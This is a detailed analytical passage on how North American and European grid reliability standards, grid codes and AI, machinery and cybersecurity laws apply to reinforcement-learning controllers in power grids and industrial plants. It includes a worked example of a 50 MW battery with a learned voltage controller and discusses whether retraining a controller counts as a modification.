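FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved CIP-010-5 and ten other revised standards. They let owners manage changes without relying only on a fixed baseline, because virtual machines (software versions of physical computers) can move between servers. This should also make frequent policy updates easier to manage. The standards probably become mandatory in July 2028, but owners can adopt them earlier.

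Several revised requirements apply only "per system capability", so an owner may use another safeguard when a system can't perform the required action. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings. The exception is for equipment that can't carry out a security measure, not for software whose decisions are hard to explain. The term could cause confusion because people often call neural networks black boxes too. FERC worried that owners would grant themselves the exception without oversight, and ordered NERC to develop criteria and mandatory reporting.

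### NERC's roadmap and the cloud

In its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), NERC reviewed the standards against newer threats. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a presentation by a NERC manager, lists AI, cloud use and network intrusion among the risks the review was to evaluate.

Attacks on AI tools came 21st out of 22 in the final ranking, above only the risk that regulation lags behind technology. In NERC's scenario, corrupted training data make an autonomous voltage system move transformer settings back and forth until the grid becomes unstable and customers lose power. None of the roadmap's recommendations is specific to AI.

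The low rank is reasonable for now, because NERC's likelihood score depends partly on past incidents and on how many systems are exposed, and few learned policies control any grid. But it would be a poor reason to ignore the risk as adoption grows. NERC describes the scores as rough categories, not precise rankings.

NERC's choice of remedies is harder to defend, because it marks only better incident response plans, out of 16 kinds of security control, as helping against attacks on AI tools. Its own scenario begins with corrupted data, so protecting information and controlling changes should help as well.

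Other parts of the roadmap matter more for learned controllers than its AI entry does. CIP requires protection for data sent between control centres, but not for data sent between a control centre and a power station or substation. Many of the older protocols on those links have no built-in encryption or check against tampering, and a learned policy depends on the accuracy of the readings it receives. In another scenario, an attack on building controls, including cooling, makes a data centre suddenly drop its demand on the grid. A supplier whose cloud runs the cooling at many large data centres could therefore become a grid risk, although CIP doesn't currently cover large electricity customers such as these data centres.

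The roadmap has had its most practical effect on cloud services, because NERC raised its project to write rules for them to high priority. The existing standards protect what they define as a "programmable electronic device", and Folkerth (2026) argues in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* that such rules can't be applied to a cloud service. A utility can't readily keep a baseline for a server that it doesn't own and that may change from one minute to the next.

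Since January 2024, revised rules have made it easier to store protected grid information in the cloud, according to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*. A utility may therefore be able to send data to the cloud for training well before it can let a cloud-hosted policy issue commands. This again favours training in the cloud and running a frozen policy on site.

NERC's team is drafting a parallel "100-series" of standards that an owner could choose for each system. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a training company's paper, says the drafts use zones and conduits, much like IEC 62443. The drafts set security objectives, and the owner explains in a written plan how each system meets them. As of August 2026, none of the new standards had been approved. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a law firm's analysis,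 gives the end of 2027 as the target for completing them.

Such a plan could cover retraining explicitly, for example by listing the tests each new version must pass and who approves it. But the supplier would often hold the evidence. Morgan Lewis expects owners to need contract terms on logging, audits and openness about changes. For a learned policy, the most important term would bar the supplier from installing a retrained version without telling the owner.

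## Grid codes and reliability standards

Grid codes are the binding technical rules that equipment must meet to connect to an electricity network. They cover how well a grid controller holds voltage or frequency, while the CIP rules govern who may change the controller. In Europe, a grid operator must refuse to connect a generating plant that fails the grid code unless a regulator grants an exception.

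Most of these rules specify what a plant must do at its connection point and let the owner choose the method. A reinforcement learning policy whose training has stopped can therefore pass the same tests as a PID controller.

### How a plant gets permission to connect

Europe's main code for generators is *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/631*. It sorts plants into types A to D, from the smallest to those that matter most to the whole system. Any plant connected at 110 kV or above is type D.

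American utilities draw on two standards from IEEE, the engineers' association. IEEE 2800 (2022) covers solar, wind and battery plants on transmission grids, and IEEE 1547 (2018) covers generators and batteries on distribution grids. Both are voluntary until a utility, state or regulator adopts them. Adoption is incomplete. A February update from PJM (2026), a grid operator in the eastern United States, lists a draft NERC guideline on adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 1547.

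| Step | EU regulation 2016/631 | IEEE 2800 | IEEE 1547 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respond correctly to frequency | Articles 13 and 15 | Clauses 6 and 7 | Clause 6 |
| Respond correctly to voltage and faults | Articles 14 to 22 | Clauses 5 and 7 | Clauses 5 and 6 |
| Test a sample of the equipment (type test) | Equipment certificates, Article 2(47) | Clause 12 | Clause 11 |
| Supply a simulation model that matches measurements | Article 15(6) | Clauses 10 and 12 | Depends on the utility |
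| Test the finished plant | Articles 44 to 50 | Clause 12 | Clause 11 |
| Report later changes | Articles 4, 14(5) and 40 | Depends on the connection agreement | Clause 11 |

A type D plant in Europe receives permission in three stages, each with its own notice. The first notice lets the owner energise the plant's internal network, the second lets the plant run for a limited period while the owner tests it, and the third lets it operate permanently. An accredited certifier can shorten the process by certifying equipment such as an inverter, which converts a battery's direct current to the grid's alternating current.

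The 2016 regulation excludes batteries, so national rules apply to them for now. *Position on the need for national connection requirements* (2025), by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, argues that such rules are needed to keep the system stable. The European Commission's *Network code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026), a draft published on 8 July, would replace the regulation and generally hold batteries to the same requirements as generators.

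ENTSO-E's Giner Folqués, in *Wind & Solar Track*, expects the new code to enter into force by the end of 2026 or early 2027. Most of its requirements would apply two years later. The Commission's reasons for the revision include renewable energy, storage, electric vehicles and the Iberian blackout of April 2025, but not new methods of control.

### A 50 MW battery with a learned voltage controller

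Suppose a 50 MW battery connects at 110 kV, which makes it type D, and a frozen policy controls the voltage at its connection point. Ten times a second, the policy reads that voltage and sets how much reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), the inverters supply. Reactive power does no useful work, but supplying more of it raises the local voltage. The inverters keep their conventional fast controls and protection.

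The new code could still change, so this example uses the 2016 regulation's figures for plants that connect through inverters.

The battery must first stay connected during a nearby short circuit. For a type D plant, the regulation requires this for about 150 milliseconds, or up to 250 on some grids, even if the voltage at the connection point falls to zero. The policy receives only one or two readings in 150 milliseconds, so the inverters have to handle the fault without it. Just afterwards, a bad command from the policy could push the recovering voltage too high and trip the plant.

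The battery also has to support frequency. When frequency $f$ falls below a threshold $f_1$, the plant must increase its output by

$$\Delta P = \frac{P_{\max}}{s}\cdot\frac{f_1 - f}{50}$$

where $P_{\max}$ is its capacity and $s$ is a setting called droop. With a droop of 5% and a threshold of 49.8 Hz, a fall to 49.6 Hz calls for an extra 4 MW. If the response takes more than two seconds to begin, the owner has to justify the delay. A conventional controller can do this job alongside the policy.

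Voltage control is the policy's own test. The operator chooses a voltage setpoint and a *slope*, which fixes how much reactive power the plant supplies for a given voltage error:

$$Q = Q_{\max}\,\frac{V_{\text{set}} - V}{\text{slope}}$$

If the plant can supply up to 20 Mvar, the slope is 5% and the voltage drops 2% below the setpoint, the plant should supply 8 Mvar. It must deliver 90% of that within a time the operator sets, between 1 and 5 seconds. It then has between 5 and 60 seconds, also set by the operator, to settle within 1 Mvar of the target.

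A controller that produces these numbers passes, whether it is a neural network or a PID loop, but the rules still constrain its design somewhat. The operator must be able to adjust the setpoint between 95 and 105% of normal voltage in steps of 1% or less, and the slope between 2 and 7% in steps of 0.5 percentage points or less. That makes at least 121 combinations, and a policy trained at only one of them will probably fail at the others.

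The supplier can feed both settings to the policy as inputs and train it on the full range. Alternatively, the formula can calculate the target, and the policy can decide only how to reach it. The second design is easier to approve, but the policy can improve little beyond the speed and smoothness of the response. It cannot choose its own target, as a cooling policy does when it picks the temperature that saves the most energy.

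Type tests are less useful for a learned policy than for inverters. A manufacturer can test one inverter in a laboratory and sell thousands of identical units, but a policy trained on a model of the local grid is used at only one site. Unless the supplier installs the same frozen policy everywhere, evidence about how the policy performs has to come from simulation and site tests.

According to Texas RE, NERC's regional body for Texas, NERC's 2026 draft guideline on commissioning inverter-based plants recommends monitoring the plant after the initial site tests, validating the model and repeating tests periodically. The guideline also has a separate item on complex plant controls and how they fail, which would be a natural place to address learned policies.

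### Conditions that the site tests leave out

The owner tests the battery under the grid conditions at the time, usually with all nearby lines in service. When lines are out, the same change in reactive power moves the voltage further, and a controller that was stable can become unstable.

A simplified loop without the slope shows how. Suppose that at each step the policy adds $k$ Mvar for every 1% of voltage error, and each Mvar moves the voltage by $X$ per cent. If $n$ identical plants all correct the same voltage, the error $e$ changes from one step to the next as follows:

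$$e_{t+1} = (1 - n\,k\,X)\,e_t$$

| Situation | $nkX$ | Error multiplied each step by | A 1% error after five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One plant, all lines in service | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0003% |
| Two plants, all lines in service | 1.6 | −0.6 | 0.08%, after swinging from side to side |
| Three plants, all lines in service | 2.4 | −1.4 | 5.4%, with growing swings |
| One plant, line outages triple $X$ | 2.4 | −1.4 | 5.4%, with growing swings |

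The policy is the same in every row, and only the case in the first row would occur on a typical test day. Each of the three plants in the third row would have passed its own test if the other two had been switched off.

A badly tuned PID loop would fail in the same way, but an engineer can read its gain from its settings and calculate the weakest grid on which it will be stable. A neural network's effective gain $k$ can differ at every combination of voltage, output and battery charge. Software can calculate $k$ for any combination the engineer selects, but that doesn't guarantee anything about the combinations in between. A rate limit on the commands would keep the swings small but wouldn't make the loop stable.

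Article 15 requires type C and D plants to remain stable during power oscillations at any operating point within their permitted range of active and reactive power. An owner whose policy passed every test could therefore still be in breach if the plant became unstable at an untested operating point.

Interactions between plants are harder for a plant owner to investigate because other companies own the neighbouring plants' controllers. The grid operator can study the controllers together, but only if it has a usable model of each one.

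### The model the grid operator needs

If the grid operator asks, the owner of a type C or D plant must supply a simulation model that behaves like the plant and agrees with the test results. The operator can also ask for documentation of the model's structure, including block diagrams.

A supplier can provide an exact copy of a frozen policy as a compiled program, whereas engineers often have to approximate conventional controllers. But the policy's block diagram is less useful than a PID loop's because it shows the neural network as a single box. An engineer can use the PID diagram to work out why a simulated plant is oscillating.

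Studies of a whole grid also tend to use standard models with few parameters. Engineers could fit one of these models to the policy's behaviour, but the fit would be reliable only near the conditions used for fitting, and the study is meant to find out what happens under other conditions.

Energy Storage Europe (2026), a trade association, objects that the draft code's modelling requirements don't address how a battery's capability depends on its charge. If the policy also reads the charge level, its response to the same voltage dip can change as the charge changes, and a model without that input can't reproduce the difference.

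In North America, NERC standard MOD-026-1 requires owners of larger plants to verify their voltage-control models against measurements. After a change that alters the plant's response, the owner has 180 days to submit revised data or a plan for a new verification. A reinforcement learning policy retrained weekly could go through about 25 versions in that time, and the grid operator's studies would be based on an outdated version.

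Texas RE explains that NERC has been revising this standard and its companion for frequency control, MOD-027-1, after a task force looked for gaps in how the standards treat inverter-based plants. A wider programme under FERC's Order 901 is also adding requirements for these plants. A July update from PJM (2026) shows new ballots on standards for operational studies. The programme addresses how inverters behave, but better models would also help with learned controllers.

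### Whether retraining is a modification

Article 4 of the 2016 regulation requires the owner of a type C or D plant to notify the grid operator before modernising the plant or replacing equipment in a way that affects its technical capabilities. The regulator may then require a new connection agreement. Retraining doesn't replace any equipment, and the battery stays at 50 MW and 20 Mvar, so an owner could argue that Article 4 doesn't apply.

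Article 14 is much harder to avoid. It requires the owner, the local grid operator and the transmission operator to agree on any change to the control schemes and settings that matter for the stability of the transmission system. The parameters of a policy that controls voltage at 110 kV look like such settings. The most sensible reading is that retraining needs consent in advance but not a new connection agreement. No regulator appears to have ruled on the question.

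The draft code may also leave open whether retraining a controller counts as "significant modernisation". The Commission has said that the revision will clarify the term, according to the EU DSO Entity, which represents distribution operators. As Energy Storage Europe describes the draft, national operators would set thresholds of 5 to 20% for changes in capacity and 10 to 20% for changes in reactive power, which retraining would not reach.

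But the draft also has a criterion for component changes. Energy Storage Europe complains that the term is unclear and that an earlier exemption for spare parts has gone. A significant modernisation requires the whole installation to comply with the new code, so if a regulator decided that a policy was a component, retraining it could trigger that requirement. This reading seems unlikely, but it would be expensive enough that an owner should get a written answer before the first update.

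The testing clause of IEEE 1547 lists changes to functional software or firmware among the events after which a utility may require new verification. Retraining a voltage controller fits that description well.

Running a fixed set of tests on each new version would help here, as it would under the cybersecurity rules. For the battery, the tests should include weak-grid cases and models of the neighbouring plants. The grid operator would still need a new model of the battery after every update.

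### Schemes that act without an operator

The battery reacts to conditions at its own connection point. Some automatic schemes act over a wider area and fall under different rules. A *remedial action scheme* detects predetermined grid conditions and takes corrective action, which it can complete before an operator has read the alarm. For example, it may disconnect a power station when both lines carrying its output have tripped.

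In North America, NERC standard PRC-012-2 covers these schemes. Before a scheme goes into service, its owner submits a description of the conditions it monitors, its logic and its actions to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a region. The coordinator normally has four months to review the scheme, which cannot go into service without its approval. Planners re-evaluate the scheme at least every five years. The owner tests its functions at least every six years, or every twelve years if a failure would have only a limited impact.

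An RL policy for emergency load shedding, like those in PNNL's simulations, would have trouble with the first step of the review. The review assumes that someone has already listed the situations the policy will respond to, but the policy is useful because it can respond to situations nobody listed. The owner could describe when the policy may act and the most load it may disconnect, but not which customers it would disconnect in every case.

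Retraining changes a scheme's logic, so PRC-012-2 treats it as a functional modification that needs a new review, unless it only corrects an existing error. At the Jiangsu team's pace of two updates a week, about 35 new versions would accumulate during a four-month review.

The definition also leaves out several kinds of automatic control. Generator controls such as voltage regulators are exempt, and this exemption would probably cover the battery. Controllers that remotely switch capacitors and reactors to regulate voltage are also exempt if operators would otherwise switch the equipment by hand. The closed-loop pilot that the Jiangsu team described did this kind of switching. In North America, a learned policy could apparently do the same job without a PRC-012-2 review, even though a mistake could affect many substations.

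Europe's system operation guideline, Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, covers what it calls *special protection schemes* in Article 37. The transmission operator must consider the effects of a malfunction and verify that the scheme is about as reliable as the main protection on transmission equipment. Engineers have decades of failure records for protective relays, but for a learned policy they would be as short of evidence as a process plant estimating a demand rate.

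For ordinary corrective actions, such as rerouting power, Article 21 requires operators to choose the most effective and economical option and to consider the risk that it will fail. A program that simulates each candidate action before choosing, like the search-based competition entries, provides some of the evidence operators need to make this choice. If a policy outputs only a single switching action, someone would have to run the simulation afterwards.

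### Certified operators and uncertified software

Grid rules also allow decisions that nobody has written down in advance, provided a qualified person makes them. NERC standard PER-003-2 requires control rooms to staff real-time reliability positions with people who have earned a NERC certificate by examination. Article 61 of the European guideline bars transmission operators' staff from running the grid unsupervised until they are trained and certified.

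A learned policy acts automatically, like a remedial action scheme, but chooses its actions case by case, as an operator does. It doesn't fit the rules for either, because its logic is hard to review and it can't hold an operator's certificate.

Grid companies certify human operators through examinations and simulator exercises, even though nobody traces an operator's decisions back to a specification. This gives some support for certifying a policy in the same way, but a short examination tells an employer a lot about a person because someone who understands one kind of overload can usually reason about another. A policy that handles 1,000 simulated overloads well may still fail on the next one for no reason that a person would recognise. An operator can also notice that a situation is strange and telephone a colleague.

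In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC said that the operator should have the final input on actions an AI generates. The paper draws on a survey of utilities and lists possible uses of AI.

This is easy to apply to an advisory tool such as Hangzhou's, where a person issues the order. It is harder to apply to the battery, which adjusts reactive power ten times a second, too fast for a person to approve each change. CISA's advice to keep a human in the loop has the same problem. The operator would instead have to set the limits and be able to switch the policy off. That fits how grids already treat conventional automatic controllers, but it gives no protection during the first few seconds of a fault.

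NERC had been more enthusiastic earlier that year. In *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, it suggested that AI might help with voltage control, stability control, restoring power after an outage, and adapting protection settings that people now change by hand. NERC called this view preliminary and said that it had compiled the list from public material, some of it AI-generated. The department had asked about benefits, which may partly explain why NERC was more positive then than in November.

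In its comments, NERC expected AI tools to ease a shortage of skilled staff by letting less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. This is hard to reconcile with the later position, because an operator who needs the tool to do the task is less likely to notice when its advice is wrong. That operator's final input is therefore a much weaker safeguard than that of someone who could do the task without the software.

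Practice in Texas is more modest than what either document describes. ERCOT manages 90% of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine-learning tools that forecast how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices, because some of these errors can go unnoticed for more than six months under its current rules.

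In its paper, ERCOT mentions reinforcement learning only as a possible technique for tasks such as relieving congestion and controlling voltage. It says AI adoption has been slow partly because the results are hard to interpret and explain. It also cites incomplete data, too few staff with machine-learning skills and the CIP limits on cloud computing. From 2022 to 2024, a working group at CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, worked on a guide to AI for system operators. The guide also treats AI mainly as help for people with too much data to absorb.

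The more recent regulatory work linked to AI concerns its electricity use. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory reliability standards for data centres and other large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC sent FERC a proposal in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). One worry is that many data centres could switch to backup power at once and leave the grid with a sudden surplus. These measures treat a data centre as a customer, regardless of what controls its equipment. If they lead to limits on how fast a data centre's demand may change, a learned cooling policy will have to stay within those limits.

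## Laws and regulators

Grid codes and functional safety standards treat a learned policy like any other controller. The AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), instead regulates products because they are AI, and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the Act to change which systems count as high-risk and to postpone those duties. It has been in force since 27 July 2026.

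A frozen policy is still an AI system under the Act. The definition covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce decisions that affect a physical environment. Such software "may" adapt after deployment but is not required to.

### The critical infrastructure category

One high-risk category in the EU AI Act covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or "the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity". According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the law, such a component directly protects the infrastructure, people or property but is "not necessary in order for the system to function". The examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm control in cloud computing centres.

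This is close to the division between a safety instrumented system (SIS) and a basic process control system (BPCS). A learned high-pressure trip in a gas plant fits the description because the plant can run without it. A learned policy in the BPCS doesn't fit, even if its mistakes might be dangerous, because the plant can't run without the controller that regulates its valves.

The Act's definition of a safety component is wider than the recital's. It covers any component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Omnibus amended the definition to exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amended article therefore covers a reinforcement learning policy that saves energy but could cause an explosion, while the recital does not. The article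 should prevail because a recital can't override it, but no court has ruled on this.

The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the European Commission interprets the Act. The Commission published them in May, before the wording of the Omnibus was final. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission has said it will adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company.

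The part on infrastructure, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), narrows the category in two ways. It follows the recital, so AI qualifies only if it performs one of six protective functions, such as detecting dangerous conditions or triggering a safe stop. It also limits the category to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical under a separate law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Applied to the kinds of plant where learned controllers already run or are on trial, the category has some odd edges:

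| Type of plant, if it were in the EU | Within the listed sectors? |
| --- | --- |
| Electricity grid | Yes |
| District heating or cooling network | Yes |
| Data centre | Yes, as digital infrastructure |
| Natural gas treatment plant, like Fadhili | Yes |
| Oil refinery, like Kawasaki | No |
| Chemical plant, like Yokkaichi | No |
| Office building or house | No |
| Nuclear power station | Only its ordinary electrical parts |

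The rules apply only if the operator is in a covered sector and is a critical entity, and the AI is a safety component. A state may keep its list of critical entities confidential, so a supplier may not know whether a customer is on it. The Commission says the customer can demand a compliant product in its contract without giving the reason.

### An optimiser, a congestion controller and a shutdown

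A reinforcement learning policy that chooses chilled-water temperatures to save electricity in a data centre is not high-risk under either the recital or the Omnibus. Its purpose is efficiency, and if it fails, the chillers' own cut-outs and the servers' thermal protection still work.

A second route into the high-risk class covers safety components of products that EU product law already regulates, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Commission gives the example of AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. Although saving fuel is not a safety function, the AI is a safety component if the appliance's design means a failure of the AI could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a high bill.

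The optimiser's legal class can therefore depend on the equipment around it, as its usage level does in TR 5469, the technical report on AI in functional safety. But the thresholds differ. TR 5469 would require a frozen, assessed policy even if the policy only made a working safety trip act more often. Under the AI Act, the owner could argue that the policy's failure endangers nobody because the trip still prevents the harm.

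A congestion controller on a grid is much harder to classify. If it only warns operators of an overload, it could fit either of two descriptions in the draft guidelines. The guidelines exclude AI that predicts outages and alerts the control centre, because the operator decides and the warning is one precaution among several, but they include AI that detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution and grid stability.

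For a controller that switches lines itself, the closest examples in the draft concern roads. The high-risk category includes AI that watches traffic and adjusts the lights, but excludes software that analyses traffic flow without changing anything. By analogy, a policy that automatically reroutes power to prevent an overload would be high-risk. Under the draft, assessors should consider whether a backup could prevent the damage. Protective relays would disconnect an overloaded line, but that may overload the next one, so the owner should probably still treat the policy as high-risk. There is a good case for excluding a policy that only looks for cheaper redispatch within limits that other equipment enforces.

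The third case, a learned shutdown function, is the clearest because its whole purpose is protective. At a gas treatment plant run by a critical entity, it falls in the infrastructure category. A chemical plant is outside that category, but the product route may apply. The European Commission's examples of safety components include AI that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown in equipment for explosive atmospheres, and AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers protective measures. The classification does not depend on whether the supplier sells the AI inside the equipment, as a later software update or as a remote service.

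The draft's remark about backups fits badly here, because an owner could install a conventional trip as a backup to the learned one and argue that the learned one is no longer a safety component. But if the owner's risk calculation relies on the learned trip to reduce risk by a factor of 10, the plant still depends on that reduction despite the backup, and the law ought to treat the learned trip as a safety component.

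Suppliers can also change a product's class by how they describe it. The intended purpose includes claims made in sales material, and the European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service won't help if the supplier advertises the product for those uses. Marketing a cooling optimiser as protection against equipment damage could make it a safety component.

The Act also has a general exemption for AI that performs only narrow or preparatory tasks. In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than a narrow supporting task.

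### What a high-risk classification requires

The supplier, which the Act calls the provider, has most of the work. It must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life and control the quality of its training data
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging
- design the system so that people can oversee and stop it
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- run a quality management system, complete a conformity assessment and register the system
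- monitor the system in service and report serious incidents, within two days if one seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

The plant owner, or deployer, must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the higher of the two limits applies.

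None of these duties sets a numerical limit. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without specifying a failure rate, so a supplier could comply and still have no failure rate to enter in a safety integrity level (SIL) calculation. For the infrastructure category, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no outside body has to examine the policy. An owner who relies on the policy as a safety function would still need the evidence that IEC 61511 requires.

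The Act is more helpful on retraining than the safety standards or the grid codes. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the supplier planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial, even if the system keeps learning in service. A supplier could define in advance which data may enter retraining, which tests each version must pass and how much its behaviour may change. The first assessment would then cover later versions that stay within those bounds. Meaningful bounds are hard to set for a neural network, since a version can pass every listed test and still behave differently in an untested state.

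An owner can also become a provider without intending to. If a plant buys an efficiency optimiser and later relies on it to prevent an accident, the owner has changed the optimiser's purpose and takes on the supplier's duties. The Omnibus requires the original supplier to help with documentation and technical access unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, which suppliers of optimisers have a strong incentive to do.

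### Late standards and later dates

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on combining the AI Act with product law |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products; AI requirements for machinery must apply by now |
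| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The infrastructure duties were due in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, largely because the harmonised standards were late. Products that follow these European standards get a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume they meet the law. Neither TR 5469 nor a SIL certificate gives this presumption. Without harmonised standards, a supplier has to argue from the Act's general wording that its testing was good enough.

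The delay matters even more on the product route. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI can still do this only if it also follows harmonised standards, or specifications the Commission has adopted in their place, that cover all the AI requirements. Until such standards or specifications exist, the manufacturer needs an outside assessor.

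Systems already in service before the relevant date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units afterwards. This is easy to apply to a mass-produced flame detector but less clear for learned policies, which suppliers often train separately for each site. A regulator could treat every new site as a new design, or treat the training method as the design and each policy as a copy. The Omnibus also does not settle whether retraining is a significant change.

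### Machinery that changes its own behaviour

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation covers compressors, pumps, robots and other equipment found in most plants. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy. The regulation lists safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning among the most hazardous products, for which the manufacturer must use an outside assessor. It also requires control systems with such behaviour to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and to let people correct the machine at any time.

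The term fits a policy that keeps learning on site. It may not fit a frozen policy, which acquired its behaviour through learning but no longer evolves. Excluding frozen policies would be strange, because the regulation's special category would then cover only components that TR 5469 would keep out of safety functions. The technical report allows continued learning only in components that can't affect safety. The wider reading, which includes any safety component whose logic came from machine learning, makes more sense because the assessor faces the same problem whether or not the policy is frozen.

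Before the Omnibus, a machine with a learned safety component would have had to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Lawmakers considered this an overlap, so they moved machinery to the part of the AI Act where few of its provisions apply directly. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the regulation becomes the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The explanatory page *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. That will be true once the new requirements apply, which could be more than 18 months after the regulation does. In the meantime, outside assessment is compulsory, but assessors have only the regulation's few sentences on self-evolving behaviour to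 use as criteria.

### European cybersecurity law

Cybersecurity law covers many operators outside the AI Act's narrow high-risk category. The NIS2 Directive requires larger companies in energy, water, digital infrastructure and other sectors to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers. They must also send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. A covered plant that lets a supplier's cloud service write its setpoints must include that supplier in its risk management, even if the AI Act does not class the control policy as high-risk.

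The Cyber Resilience Act places duties on makers of connected products, mostly from December 2027. Under the Omnibus, high-risk AI that satisfies its conditions also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This saves duplicate paperwork, but the supplier still has to demonstrate accuracy and robustness separately.

Grid companies are also subject to the European Commission's *Network code on sector-specific rules for cybersecurity aspects of cross-border electricity flows* (2024), which sorts electricity companies by how much harm an attack on their processes could do. The *Supporting document risk assessment methodology v1.0* estimates the consequences of an attacker compromising the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information those processes use. The assessment would miss harm from a learned policy that misjudges ordinary operating conditions, because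 no such compromise is involved.

### Binding and voluntary rules in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, and its binding rules concern hazards and equipment. Utilities must follow the CIP and other reliability standards. Plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals must follow the process safety management rule of OSHA, the workplace safety agency. That rule requires a hazard analysis and a written procedure for changes to technology, equipment or operating procedures, except like-for-like replacements. Connecting a learned policy to a plant's valves is clearly such a change. Retraining the policy seems to be one too, though an owner might treat it as routine controller tuning.

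Federal documents that address AI in infrastructure are mostly voluntary. They include the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, a 2024 framework from the Department of Homeland Security that divides responsibilities among AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure owners, and NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's framework is a general method for finding, measuring and managing risks, and it sets no performance limits for a controller. It can become binding when a contract or a state law refers to it.

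Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires deployers to write a risk management policy when AI controls a critical infrastructure facility, wholly or in part. The policy must take account of NIST's framework or another recognised one, though a plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the law. The Act's main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing, and its infrastructure clause places only light duties on deployers. They write the policy after deploying the system, so the law doesn't require anyone to examine a controller before it starts operating equipment.

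### Britain, Japan and China

Britain relies on its existing regulators to oversee AI. Ofgem, the energy regulator, published guidance on AI in May 2025 that covers safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability without adding licence conditions. In factories and process plants, the Health and Safety Executive enforces a general duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, whatever technology causes them. Operators of the most hazardous sites must also submit a safety report and revise it before making a change that could significantly affect the risk of a major accident. An owner who installs a learned policy therefore can't wait for an AI rule before justifying it. But the law doesn't specify what evidence would be enough, and neither inspectors nor owners have an accepted way to estimate the policy's demand rate.

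Japan's economy ministry, labour ministry and fire agency wrote guidelines on AI reliability in plant safety for refineries and chemical plants, first issued in 2020. The owner starts with what the plant needs, such as fewer missed faults, then derives what the AI component must achieve, and finally chooses requirements for the data, training and testing. Under this process, the Kawasaki system was required to indicate when conditions lay outside its training data. The guidelines are voluntary, and existing plant safety laws still apply. They are more useful to engineers than the AI Act's general duties because they are more specific, starting from a particular plant and failure.

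China's policy on AI in energy mainly promotes adoption. In September 2025, the national planning agency and the energy regulator set targets for 2027, including at least five specialised large models in extensive use across grids, power generation, coal, and oil and gas. The regulator's list of 93 AI projects is part of the same effort.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators examine safety-related changes in more detail than regulators in other industries do. In the United States, a plant owner may change the facility without prior approval only if the change passes several tests. One test is that the change must not cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction. If a learned policy could affect such equipment, the owner would have to estimate how likely the policy is to fail. Nobody yet knows how to make that estimate, so the owner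 would need the regulator's approval.

In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear plants. The regulators advise developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. An advisory tool for scheduling inspections can therefore receive much lighter scrutiny than a program that moves control rods. The EU's draft guidelines leave reactor safety to nuclear law. Little protection is lost as a result, because a nuclear regulator can refuse a learned safety function outright, whereas the AI Act would let the supplier assess it.

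### New AI rules or existing sector law

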